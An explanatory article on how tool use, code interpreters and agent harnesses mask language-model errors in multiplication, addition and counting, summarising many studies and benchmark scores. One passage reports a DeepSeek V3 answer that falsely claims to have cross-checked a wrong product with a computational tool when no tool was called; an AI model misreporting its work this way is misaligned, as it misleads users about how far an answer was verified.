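# AI model failures that tools, code execution and scaffolding hide

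## The model alone and the system around it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every fragment that could come next. Few people use the model alone. Chat products and coding assistants surround it with ordinary software that supplies instructions, runs programs, searches the web and ends the process when an answer is ready. Engineers call this software the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. Users interact with the whole system, which consists of the model, its harness, its tools and its limits on time and text.

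What AI can do depends on whether it has tools. A trained model without them is prone to mistakes in long arithmetic, counting and exact recall. A system built on the same model can get the same questions right by running a program or looking up a source. Multiplication is a good example because anyone with a calculator can check the answer.

### Tokens and the forward pass

Before text reaches the network, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, or chunks of a number. According to *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5's tokenizer splits a run of digits into groups of three from the left, with a shorter token for any one or two digits left over, while Gemini 2.5 appears to use one token per digit. The number 483920175364 therefore enters GPT-5 as four tokens and Gemini 2.5 as twelve.

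The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a second component transforms the result. The network then outputs a probability for each possible next token. This whole run is called a forward pass. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and starts the next pass. Every pass uses the same number of layers, however hard the question is, so the network uses as many layers to produce a digit of a long product as to finish a cliché.

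Long multiplication strains this arrangement. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, and call them $a_i$ and $b_j$. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, build the product column by column. The total for column $k$ is

$$t_k = r_{k-1} + \sum_{i=0}^{k} a_i \, b_{k-i}$$

where $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the column to the right (zero for the first column) and any digit beyond the end of a factor counts as zero. The last digit of $t_k$ goes into the product, and whatever stands in front of it is the carry into the next column. For 12 × 34 the columns give 8, then 6 + 4 = 10 (write 0, carry 1), then 3 + 1 = 4, hence 408. Each digit depends on all the digit products in its own column and in every column to its right.

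The product of the 12-digit numbers 483920175364 and 729156038417 is 352853317978474160958788. If the product is split into groups of three digits, the fifth from the left is 474. Calculating that group requires adding four products of three-digit groups and a carry of 447, which depends on six more products. A model that writes from left to right must produce 474 before it has written any of the three groups that the carry comes from. The opening digits are easier because 484 × 729 gives a close estimate of them.

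Bai and colleagues tested whether a network can learn to multiply without writing out the steps. They trained a small two-layer network on products of four-digit numbers, showing it only questions and answers, and it got fewer than 1% right. A twelve-layer version did no better. The network learned the outermost digits but never the middle ones. They then trained a second two-layer network on examples that included the written partial products, and deleted a few of those steps at each stage of training until only the question and answer remained. That network reached 100%. Its first layer computed products of digit pairs and stored them at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieved them when needed. So the architecture can do four-digit multiplication without written steps, although ordinary training failed to find the method. Multiplying 12-digit numbers takes nine times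 as many digit products (144 instead of 16), and the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work at that size.

### Written working as memory

When a model writes out its working before the answer, each token it writes becomes input to all later forward passes. Each extra token also adds a forward pass, which gives the model more computation. The model can write an intermediate value into the text and attend to it in later passes, so it doesn't have to compute and use the value within a single pass.

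*Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, a 2026 paper on training a model to multiply, breaks the work into small steps: multiply two digits, add the carry, pick out a digit, and attach it to the left of the result. For 5847 × 2, the steps are: 7 × 2 = 14, write 4 and carry 1; 4 × 2 + 1 = 9; 8 × 2 = 16, write 6 and carry 1; 5 × 2 + 1 = 11. The answer is 11694, and no line requires more than a single-digit product and a small sum. Ni's 2026 survey of elementary number skills, *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, describes this kind of writing as an external working memory.

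Written steps also let a model combine what it already knows to solve unfamiliar problems. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) illustrates this with a model trained only on single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition, which can still work out 4 × 23 as 80 + 12.

Writing out the working makes the output longer. For addition, the number of carries grows in proportion to the number of digits, but for the school method of multiplication, the number of steps grows with its square. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves, for a simplified class of networks, that the working for multiplication must grow at least in proportion to the number of digits. This minimum grows more slowly than the school method, so shorter methods may exist.

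### One tool call, step by step

A tool call is a piece of text that the model writes and the harness executes. The model itself never runs anything.

Before the conversation starts, the harness puts a description of each available tool and the required request format in the model's context (the text the network takes as input). The user then asks for the product. The model may generate a call to the code tool containing the line `print(483920175364 * 729156038417)`. The harness detects the call, stops the model, runs the program in an isolated environment and adds the output to the context as more tokens. The model then runs further forward passes to write its answer and can copy the 24 digits from its context.

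A tool that runs programs in this way is called a code interpreter. Retrieval uses the same loop, with a search engine, database or file in place of the interpreter. In the experiments in *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the search tool returned up to five results, each with a title, snippet and address, and the model used them to write its answer.

Wu and colleagues ran seven models under three policies: no tool, a compulsory tool call, and a free choice, in which the model's output determines whether a call happens. Even their calculator, which is deterministic and costs nothing to run, works only if the model picks the right computation and writes a valid expression for it.

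### One product, four configurations

A configuration consists of the model being tested and its reasoning setting, tools, harness and budget. The same 12-digit multiplication appears below in four configurations, all of which could use the same model weights.

When a model answers a multiplication directly, it writes only the product. If each token holds three digits, a 24-digit product takes eight forward passes. All the computation happens inside those passes, and an error can arise anywhere in them without leaving a visible trace. The result usually looks plausible. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on nearly 17,000 multiplications, none harder than three digits by four, and accepted only immediate answers. Qwen3.5-2B, an open model from Alibaba, got 56.4% right overall and only 26.5% right on products of two three-digit numbers, but its wrong answers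 were off by just 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit still had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. The other model families showed no such pattern.

Larger models do better at arithmetic but still often fail, at least in the 2025 generation. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested multiplication of numbers with up to 15 significant digits and marked answers on the first 15 digits of the result. GPT-5 at its minimum reasoning setting used about 21 tokens per problem and got 14.2% exactly right.

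**With reasoning**, the model writes out its working before it answers. The network still does all the computing, spread over thousands of passes. At its maximum reasoning setting, the same GPT-5 reached 97.8% in the same test, using an average of 8,749 tokens per problem. Any line of the working can introduce an error, through a misread digit, a wrong digit product, a dropped carry or a partial product shifted one column. If each of the 144 digit products in the 12-digit problem had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the final answer would be right about 87% of the time, before counting mistakes in the additions. Models that recheck their lines can beat that figure. Long working doesn't guarantee a high score. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 11,901 tokens per problem and got 42.2%.

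*Sketchpad* (2026) compares newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at high reasoning. Each of these three solved all 20 products at every length tested, from 2 to 20 digits. The smaller open model gpt-oss-120b solved 3 out of 20 at the longest length. Kreitner and colleagues told the closed models they tested not to use tools, but still treat the scores as an upper bound because outsiders cannot check what runs on a company's servers. The same caution applies to the perfect scores in *Sketchpad*, and 20 problems per length could miss an error rate of a few per cent.

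**With a code interpreter**, Python does the multiplication, and because it multiplies whole numbers exactly at any length, this step is almost certain to be right. The model still has to write the call, copy 24 digits into the program and copy 24 digits out of the result. Ni concludes that the method moves the burden without removing it. Bie and colleagues found that, even on the simpler task of addition, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution made errors when it skipped the tool or miscopied its output. The choice of tool also matters. A calculator that uses standard floating-point numbers keeps only 15 to 17 significant digits, so at least the last seven digits of this product would be unreliable.

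**Inside an agent harness.** Here the multiplication is one step in a longer job, such as taking the two numbers from a spreadsheet and putting their product in a report. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness and divides the harness into six parts. The observation interface determines how the spreadsheet appears to the model, and the context manager determines which earlier text remains in view. The control loop either starts another step or ends the job. The action interface runs the code, a store keeps files and intermediate results, and a verification layer checks the outcome and enforces permissions.

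The processor still does the multiplying, but errors can enter in more places. If a spreadsheet abbreviates the first number to 4.8392E+11, the interpreter receives the wrong factor, even though it multiplies correctly. A context manager may drop the line that held the second factor. But this configuration can also remove errors that a bare interpreter leaves in. A program can directly read the numbers from the file and write the product into the report, so the network copies no digits, and the verification layer can repeat the multiplication and compare the results.

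### How tools came to language models

In late 2022 Luyu Gao and colleagues published a method called program-aided language models. Their prompts contained worked examples with the reasoning written as Python code. The model imitated these examples, and an interpreter ran the resulting program to get the answer. They also made a harder test by replacing the small numbers in school word problems with large ones, which Wu and colleagues still use under the name GSM-Hard. In 2023 Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta presented Toolformer, a model that learned to insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and other services into its own text. Its training kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict. The same year OpenAI added a code interpreter to ChatGPT, so ordinary users could have code run by asking.

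Developers have since moved tool use from the prompt into training and into the product. Most of the open models that Wu and colleagues tested come with a trained format for tool calls. Gemma 3 does not reliably offer one, so it needed a hand-written prompt for deciding whether to call a tool. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's interface builds the harness and manages the exchange, so outside researchers don't write that part. Bolton and colleagues observe that production models often use tools for larger calculations but are still fallible.

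### Masked and repaired failures

A failure is masked if the network alone still gets a multiplication wrong but the system gets it right as long as the tool is available, called and used correctly. If the network alone no longer makes the mistake over a stated range of cases, the failure is repaired. Telling the two apart requires a test with the tools switched off. A masked failure can reappear in the system's output whenever one of the conditions that hid it no longer holds, for instance when a company disables code execution to save money or when the model answers without calling a tool.

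In practice, it matters when and how often a weakness hidden by tools or scaffolding resurfaces. Forecasters also have to decide whether to predict the ability of the model or of the deployed system. In 2025, GPT-5 scored 14% or 98% on long multiplication depending only on its reasoning setting, so that setting could have decided a bet on its ability.

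## Arithmetic with and without a calculator

Adding two numbers takes much less work than multiplying them. Each column has only two digits, the carry is never more than 1, and a hundred-digit sum takes about a hundred small steps. One might therefore expect a model that struggles with long products to add reliably. In February 2026, Bie and colleagues, a team of six researchers at Google, published a large test of how reliably models add.

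### Ten thousand additions

For every length from 1 to 100 digits, the models were given 100 pairs of random numbers of that length, each with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." None of the other wordings tested clearly helped. A program deleted the commas from each reply, found the run of digits closest to the true sum, and accepted the reply if that run matched exactly. This marking was lenient, since a reply that gave the right sum and then a wrong one still counted as correct.

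The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. All date from 2025 or earlier. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro twice, once with code execution. The study doesn't give the reasoning settings, and a reasoning model asked for "just the answer" can still work in hidden text first, so it is uncertain whether the scores describe direct answers or answers with reasoning.

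Without code execution, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Bigger models generally did better than smaller ones, but all were clearly less accurate than a simple calculator, especially beyond 50 digits. Longer sums were not always harder. For example, GPT-5 did better at every third length.

### Misaligned numbers and wrong carries

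Two kinds of mistake account for most of the wrong answers. One is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted left or right. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006, and shifting it three places gives 555,678,456. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched the sum for a shift of up to ten places. A random answer would pass that test about 0.002% of the time.

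A close carry error is a wrong decision about whether to carry when a column adds up to 9 or 10, just below or exactly at the point where a carry is needed. In 11 + 19, the ones column adds up to 10, and a model that fails to carry writes twenty-something instead of 30. In 10 + 19, the ones column adds up to 9, and a model that carries anyway writes thirty-something instead of 29. Bie and colleagues classified the first wrong digit from the left as a close carry error if it was too small by one and the column to its right totalled 10, or too large by one and that column totalled 9.

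| Model | Digits per token | Errors that were misalignments or close carries | Usual misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% | slips in both directions |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% | 1 place |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, and most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the true sum and sometimes ran to thousands of digits. A missed carry is much harder for a reader to notice than a misalignment, because it often changes only a digit or two, while a misalignment usually makes most of the answer wrong.

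The sizes of the slips suggest that the tokenizer plays a role. Models that read digits in groups of three tend to slip by three places, which is one whole token, and models that read single digits tend to slip by one. GPT-5 also did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. A 75-digit number fills 25 tokens exactly, while a 76-digit number ends in a token that holds a single digit. The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also vary with a period of three digits, but those of the models that read single digits don't. The single-digit models tended to make more misalignment errors overall, so Bie and colleagues suspect that long tokens help and that mixing token lengths cancels some of the benefit.

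Close carries, like the middle digits of a long product, are hard because the model needs each carry before it has written the columns that the carry comes from. Bolton and colleagues describe this with a quantity called carry potential, which is the sum of the column totals to the right of a digit, with the nearest divided by 10, the next by 100 and so on. The whole-number part is the carry. If the next two columns total 9 and 9, the potential is 0.99 and nothing carries. If they total 9 and 10, it is 1.00 and a 1 carries. According to the "noisy quantisation" account of addition errors, the network holds an approximate value of this kind, and a little noise pushes a value near a whole number to the wrong side.

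*The Shape of Addition* (2026) tests whether a model has the right column totals when it gets a sum wrong. The researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that reads the model's internal values, to recover the total of a column in sums of three numbers. The probe did this well, though not perfectly, which suggests that in most errors the model has the correct column total but gets the carry wrong, and in a minority it adds the column incorrectly.

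A model can partly encode the right answer even when it writes the wrong one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave three-digit additions to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and trained probes on its internal state just before it answered. The probes recovered the first digit of the true sum more than 90% of the time, on a set where half of the model's answers were wrong. To check whether the probes were doing the addition themselves, the researchers tested an early layer, where the probes could easily read the two input numbers but not the sum. They concluded that the probes sharpen a noisy signal that the model fails to turn into output. Similar probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether an answer would be wrong. Using them to trigger a second attempt at suspect steps in word problems fixed up to 11% of the wrong steps and spoiled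 none of the right ones.

### The independent-error formula

Suppose that a model handles every other column correctly and gets each close carry wrong with probability $p$, whatever happened in the columns before. A sum with $n$ close carries then comes out right with probability

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-p)^n .$$

A random hundred-digit sum contains about 19 close carries, because of the 100 possible digit pairs, 10 add up to 9 and another 9 add up to 10. (Incoming carries turn some column totals of 8 into 9 and some of 10 into 11, but the expected count stays at about 19.) If the model misses each close carry with probability $p = 0.02$, it gets $0.98^{19}$, or about 68%, of hundred-digit sums right. It gets about 93% of 20-digit sums right and about 2% of thousand-digit sums. To reach 99% at a hundred digits, it could miss at most about one close carry in 1,900.

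Bie and colleagues tested whether errors on close carries are independent, using sums with exactly 15 close carries, which are typically about 75 digits long. For each model, they set $p$, the chance of missing a close carry, to match the model's overall error rate on these sums. They then counted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake. If errors are independent, the chance of exactly $i$ successes before the first failure is $p(1-p)^i$. The observed pattern was often close to this, and closest for Gemma 3 27B. Several models were less likely to miss the last close carry, which fits their generally higher accuracy on the final digits of a sum.

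On this account, longer sums are harder mainly because they give the model more chances to make a mistake, and the error rate per carry doesn't rise along the number. The formula leaves out errors from misaligned digits, so it describes Claude Opus 4.1 better than GPT-5.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* that a model which has learned the rule of addition should either keep working on longer numbers or get worse gradually, as memory and precision run short. In models whose training lengths they could compare with the test, they instead found nearly perfect sums up to the longest numbers in training and a collapse just beyond. Six known remedies often extended the range, but none removed the collapse. A gradual decline with independent carry errors looks more like a rule that a model applies unreliably, but Bie and colleagues conclude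 that current models have found error-prone strategies rather than a reliable way to add. Both views fit the data, because accuracy measured over a limited range of lengths can't show which procedure a network uses.

### Why ordinary training misses multiplication

Multiplication is a harder case because training can fail to produce any working procedure. The 2-layer and 12-layer networks that Bai and colleagues trained stayed under 1% accuracy on four-digit products, even though the researchers wrote the numbers with the last digit first so that the models could carry in the same order as a pupil does on paper.

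During training, the network learned the first digit and the last two digits of the product almost immediately, and the third from the end later. The error on the four digits in between levelled off and stayed there. After training, the network got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole answers. Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error, although a much better set of weights exists. The fourth digit from the end depends on ten products of digit pairs, four from its own column and six from the columns to its right, and the network never learned to combine them.

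To supply what was missing, Bai and colleagues trained the network on the running sum, the column total $t_k$ including the carry from the right. At each digit of the answer, a simple linear readout attached to two of the second layer's attention heads had to predict the running sum, and training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{running sum}} ,$$

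where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added signal. With this change, a two-layer network got 99% of four-digit products right without any written working. It learned the outer digits first and then worked inwards. Its attention patterns resembled those of the network that Bai and colleagues had trained by gradually deleting written steps.

The remedy requires someone to know the right intermediate value and calculate it for every training example. Anyone who can do that for multiplication already has a program that multiplies. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the signal is specific to their task and hope more general signals exist.

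The finding is also narrower than popular accounts suggested, because the experiments used small networks trained from scratch to answer directly. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* said that even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit products. But Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters that levelled off at 95% accuracy, and by May 2025 several models that write out their working could multiply seven-digit numbers.

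Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that multiplication only seems to need information from distant digits because researchers present it as a line of text. Wei laid out two binary numbers as a grid in which each cell holds the product of one bit from each number, so that every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the step from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. When applied repeatedly, it correctly multiplied every tested pair of numbers up to 4,096 bits long (about 1,233 decimal digits each). A transformer on the same grid learned the single step perfectly but failed when it had to repeat it.

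The grid supplies much of the computation, since it contains every partial product before the network starts. Wei accepts that the long-range dependency is real for a transformer reading a string of digits, as language models do. His result is a good argument that the difficulty comes from the format and the architecture together, but it doesn't make multiplication easier for a language model that has only the string.

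There is also direct evidence that ordinary language models could hold an exact procedure. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent added addition to two small Qwen models by writing new neurons and attention heads into their weights. Over ten sessions, every modified model got every sum right in a hidden test with 100 problems at each length from 1 to 30 digits, although the agent could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits. A model given ordinary fine-tuning on the same practice material lost accuracy as the numbers grew. The network therefore had room for an exact adder that works up to at least 30 digits, but training had not produced one.

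### Multiplication scores in 2026

*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) tested models on the same 10,000 multiplications as text, as images and, where possible, as speech. It measured difficulty by arithmetic load, the number of digits in both factors times the number of non-zero digits. For 47 × 36 the load is 4 × 4 = 16. Two four-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 64, and two five-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 100.

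Accuracy fell steeply as the load grew. For GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, the fitted curve on typed numerals crosses 50% at a load of about 69. It implies about 99% accuracy when multiplying two three-digit numbers without zeros, 68% for two four-digit numbers and under 1% for two five-digit numbers. Grok 4.20 also crossed 50% near a load of 70 on typed numerals, but at only 51 on images of numbers spelled out in words. Misreading wasn't the main cause of the errors, since in separate checks models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, even where they multiplied them badly.

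Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100. When Balter and colleagues gave it harder problems, it began to fail at a load of about 360, for example on 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. It also wrote at least ten times as much text as the other models and took more than an hour for each kind of input, while they took minutes. The gap between models is therefore partly due to how much working they wrote, and GPT-5.4's curve probably reflects its short answers more than the limit of what it can do with long reasoning.

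Balter and colleagues also apply the independent-error formula to multiplication, with $n$ as the number of small digit operations. Long multiplication needs many more of these than addition, so the same error rate per operation lowers accuracy much more. The individual errors follow a less regular pattern than in addition, however. Bolton and colleagues found no concentration of errors near carry boundaries in two-digit products, and the noisy-quantisation curve fitted their data worse than a flat line. In multiplication, the carry potential can reach 17, as it does in the tens column of 99 × 99, because partial products are added in the same column. Products without any carries were still easier, and in the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns most wrong digits were off by exactly one.

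Training a model to write out one particular multiplication method didn't help. Balter and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on about 1,000 worked examples of column multiplication, of splitting a factor into parts, or of rounding and correcting. On 144 test problems, the three fine-tuned versions of the smaller model together changed 113 answers from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. For the larger model, the counts were 117 and four. The worked examples steered the models away from methods they already handled better. By contrast, the running-sum signal supplied the values that the answer depends on.

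An informal check gives a more favourable picture of the strongest models. *LLM Mental Math* (2025) tests 67 models on seven products, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, with five tries at each. In its June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Mini each got 30, and Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10. The results don't include the models' reasoning settings. A perfect score shows success on only seven problems, because five tries at the same product are much weaker evidence than five different products.

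In the May 2025 baseline run, described in *are llms any good at mental math*, about 50 models had one try each. Of these, 58% correctly multiplied a five-digit number by a four-digit number, 24% solved the six-digit problem and 10% the seven-digit problem. None was marked right on the nine-digit problem, but that zero is unreliable because the answer key was wrong. JavaScript calculated the key, and it rounded the true product of about 122 quadrillion because its ordinary numbers are exact only up to about 9 quadrillion. The 2026 update corrected the key but did not retest the older models.

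Written working needs checking, as a 2025 answer from DeepSeek V3 shows. Asked for 1,234,567 × 8,901,234, the model tried several methods that gave different results. It then wrote that it had cross-checked the result with "a reliable computational tool" and gave 10,989,343,694,778, but it had made no tool call. The true product is 10,989,169,755,678. The answer was off by less than 0.002%, and the claimed check made it look more trustworthy than the working justified.

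### Long sums in late 2026

*Sketchpad*, from 31 October 2026, includes the closest thing to a rerun of the Google test on current models, with reasoning set to high. It covers the products of up to 20 digits, which the three strongest models got entirely right, and sums of 10 to 1,000 digits, with 20 problems at each length. Over all 220 problems, GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All of their mistakes were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, whereas most of the 2025 models had begun to fail at shorter lengths.

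The independent-error formula gives a rough estimate of the improvement. The 40 sums of 300 and 1,000 digits contain about 4,900 close carries. If all three of GPT-6.1 Sol's errors were close-carry slips, its $p$ would be about 0.0006, or one in 1,600, and it would get about 99% of hundred-digit sums right. This estimate is based on only three errors, and a model that rechecks its working may not follow the formula.

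Weaker models failed differently. Five open-weight models scored between 149 and 199, mostly because they reached their 32,768-token limit on the long sums and products. A harness can detect an unfinished answer and retry. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong sums were complete, well within the limit, and in the same form as its correct ones, so nothing in the output showed they were wrong.

*Sketchpad* presents a way to make a small model's arithmetic exact using software that does no arithmetic itself. Mostafa Mohsenvand of the MIT Media Lab fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, which on its own had solved 23 of the 220 problems without written working and 3 with it. In his system, a program lays out the sum as on squared paper and shows the model three cells at a time. The model returns a digit, a carry and the next operation, and the program writes them down and moves along. The model can be shown only 2,446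 different views. Mohsenvand checked every one and proved that a model correct on all of them is correct on numbers of any length, provided the surrounding program works as intended. The system solved all 220 problems.

In ordinary written reasoning, by contrast, each step can depend on everything the model has written so far, and Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests can then guarantee correct answers at greater lengths. A score of 20 out of 20 on twenty-digit products is good evidence about products of that size, but it can't rule out failures on longer ones.

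### The same sums with code execution

A code interpreter also takes over the arithmetic. When Bie and colleagues gave their addition problems to Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, it was far more accurate than any other configuration, and it was the only one whose accuracy didn't fall substantially as the numbers grew. The model usually wrote a short Python script and reported its output, so the close carries that had caused it to make mistakes no longer mattered.

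Bie and colleagues trace the remaining errors to two causes. One is that the model sometimes answered without running any code. The request never mentioned a tool, so the model's generated text determined whether it called one. Wu and colleagues study this choice with a calculator. When the model ran no code, the system was no better than the network alone and had the same risk of misalignments and missed carries.

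In the other cases the script ran but the model miscopied the result. The independent-error formula also applies here, with $n$ as the number of digits to copy. Adding two 100-digit numbers means copying about 200 digits into the script and 100 out of it, one token at a time. If the model miscopied one digit in 10,000, about 3% of its answers would be wrong even if the interpreter added correctly. At one in 100,000, about 0.3% would be wrong.

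## Counting with and without code

Language models miscount even though counting should be easier than addition, since each step only adds one. Letters in a word are hard to count because the tokenizer packs several into one token. Items in a long list are hard to count because the model has to keep a running total that isn't written in the text. A code interpreter makes counting letters easy because the model only has to copy one word into a program, but the model can make mistakes when copying a long list.

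### Letters in a word

A tokenizer may split *strawberry* into two or three pieces, so the network never receives its ten letters individually. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, gives this as the reason language models until recently couldn't count the r's in the word.

By late 2025 the leading chat products correctly answered how many r's are in "strawberry", but small changes to the question still caused mistakes. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reproduces screenshots from 16 November 2025 of such mistakes by ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. Gemini, for example, failed when the word had an extra r and the question contained a distracting parenthesis. Screenshots from January 2026 suggest that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question. This evidence comes from a few attempts with models that are now almost a year old, so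 it doesn't show how common the mistakes were or whether current products still make them.

Tokens are only part of the explanation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 questions, such as how many i's there are in *distribution*. The models had to answer in a single forward pass, and the true count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from random guessing, and the Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered 1 whatever the word. Yet linear probes, which take only a weighted sum of the network's internal values, could recover letter counts from the early and middle layers. Components in the last layers then lowered the probability of the right answer. The larger models showed the same pattern. These models date from 2024 and couldn't write out their working,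 so their scores don't describe today's chat products. But the results show that some information about letters gets through the tokens and is lost later.

With a code interpreter, the model writes `"strawberry".count("r")` and the program returns 3. The system can still miscount if the model corrects an unusual spelling while retyping the word.

### How far models can count

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 models a row of identical items, usually the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked how many there were. They started with one item and added one at a time, asking once at each length, until the answers had clearly gone wrong. The models had no tools and could write up to 8,192 tokens per question. Many of the models were tested both with and without reasoning, which gave 296 measurements in total.

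Counting capacity is the length up to which a model gives the exact count more often than not. To find it, Dai and Fan split the record of $n$ answers at some length $k$. If $c_1$ of the answers up to $k$ and $c_2$ of the later ones are right, the success rates on the two sides are $p_1 = c_1/k$ and $p_2 = c_2/(n-k)$, and the log-likelihood of the split is

$$\ell(k) = c_1 \ln p_1 + (k-c_1)\ln(1-p_1) + c_2 \ln p_2 + (n-k-c_2)\ln(1-p_2).$$

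The capacity is the $k$ with the highest value, provided that $p_1$ is above one half and $p_2$ is below it. That value must also exceed the value for a single success rate over the whole record by more than $\ln n$, so that a few stray errors aren't mistaken for a limit.

Suppose a model is right at 88 of the first 90 lengths and at 3 of the next 30. Splitting at 90 gives success rates of 98% and 10%, and improves the log-likelihood by about 47 over a single rate of 76%. That is far above the threshold of $\ln 120$, or 4.8, so the capacity is 90, even if one of the two early mistakes came at 12 items. The position of the first mistake would be a poor measure of capacity, because in 284 of the 296 measurements the model was right again at some greater length.

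The median counting capacity was 50 items. The highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning, out of a possible 3,000. The median model lost count after 0.045% of its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

Capacity has grown far more slowly than the context window. Median capacity rose 1.6-fold, from 35 for models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median window grew about 80-fold, from roughly 12,000 tokens to a million. But the 2023 group contains only four models. From 2024 to 2026, median capacity doubled, from 27 to 56, and the median window grew about eightfold.

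Newer models don't always count further than the ones they replace. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 620 items, while Claude Opus 4.7 reached only about 157. The table gives some of the capacities that Dai and Fan measured.

| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 445 | 404 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
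| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

A second scan of the same model can differ from the first by 20% to 30%, so the smaller gaps in the table mean little. The study also predates GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, the models that were almost perfect on long sums in *Sketchpad*.

Counting accuracy falls more abruptly than the independent-error formula predicts, though that formula fits addition fairly well. The formula assumes one chance of a slip per item, so a model that got 80% right at 100 items would still get 20% right at about 720. GPT-5.4 dropped from 80% to 20% between 205 and 216 items. Across the models, this drop typically spanned a number of items equal to about a tenth of the capacity. A model makes only isolated mistakes up to its limit and is almost always wrong soon after it.

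Many wrong answers are off by a round number. Beyond its counting limit, 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. The last digit was usually correct. When Dai and Fan asked for the answer in English words, the model often made the same mistake, which rules out a slip in writing the final numeral. Other wrong answers are a round number, such as 200, regardless of the true count.

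The choice of symbol also matters. Claude Sonnet 5 could count to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. In a comparison of 16 models and 11 list formats, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale) and format for 6%. The ranking of models is therefore fairly stable across formats, but the figure of 89 describes only Claude Sonnet 5 on comma-separated lists.

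### Why written working doesn't help

Written working helps a lot with long multiplication, but it made no difference to counting for the typical model. Across the 77 models in which Dai and Fan could reliably switch reasoning on and off, the median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning as without.

Capacity rose by more than half in seven individual models and fell by more than a third in two. Dai and Fan retested 16 of the 77 models with four times the token allowance because they had run out of tokens before their counting failed. This moved the median change for all 77 models from zero to one extra item, although ten of the 16 still yielded only a lower bound. A larger allowance might help some of them, but there is no sign that it would help the typical model.

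Dai and Fan argue that writing out its working helps a model only if it can tie each value it writes to a place in the text. In the list +7, −3, +12, a model that has written "after −3, the total is 4" can find −3 and go on to the next entry. In a row of identical a's, the model can write "40 so far" but can't use that note to find where it stopped, because the fortieth a looks just like the forty-first.

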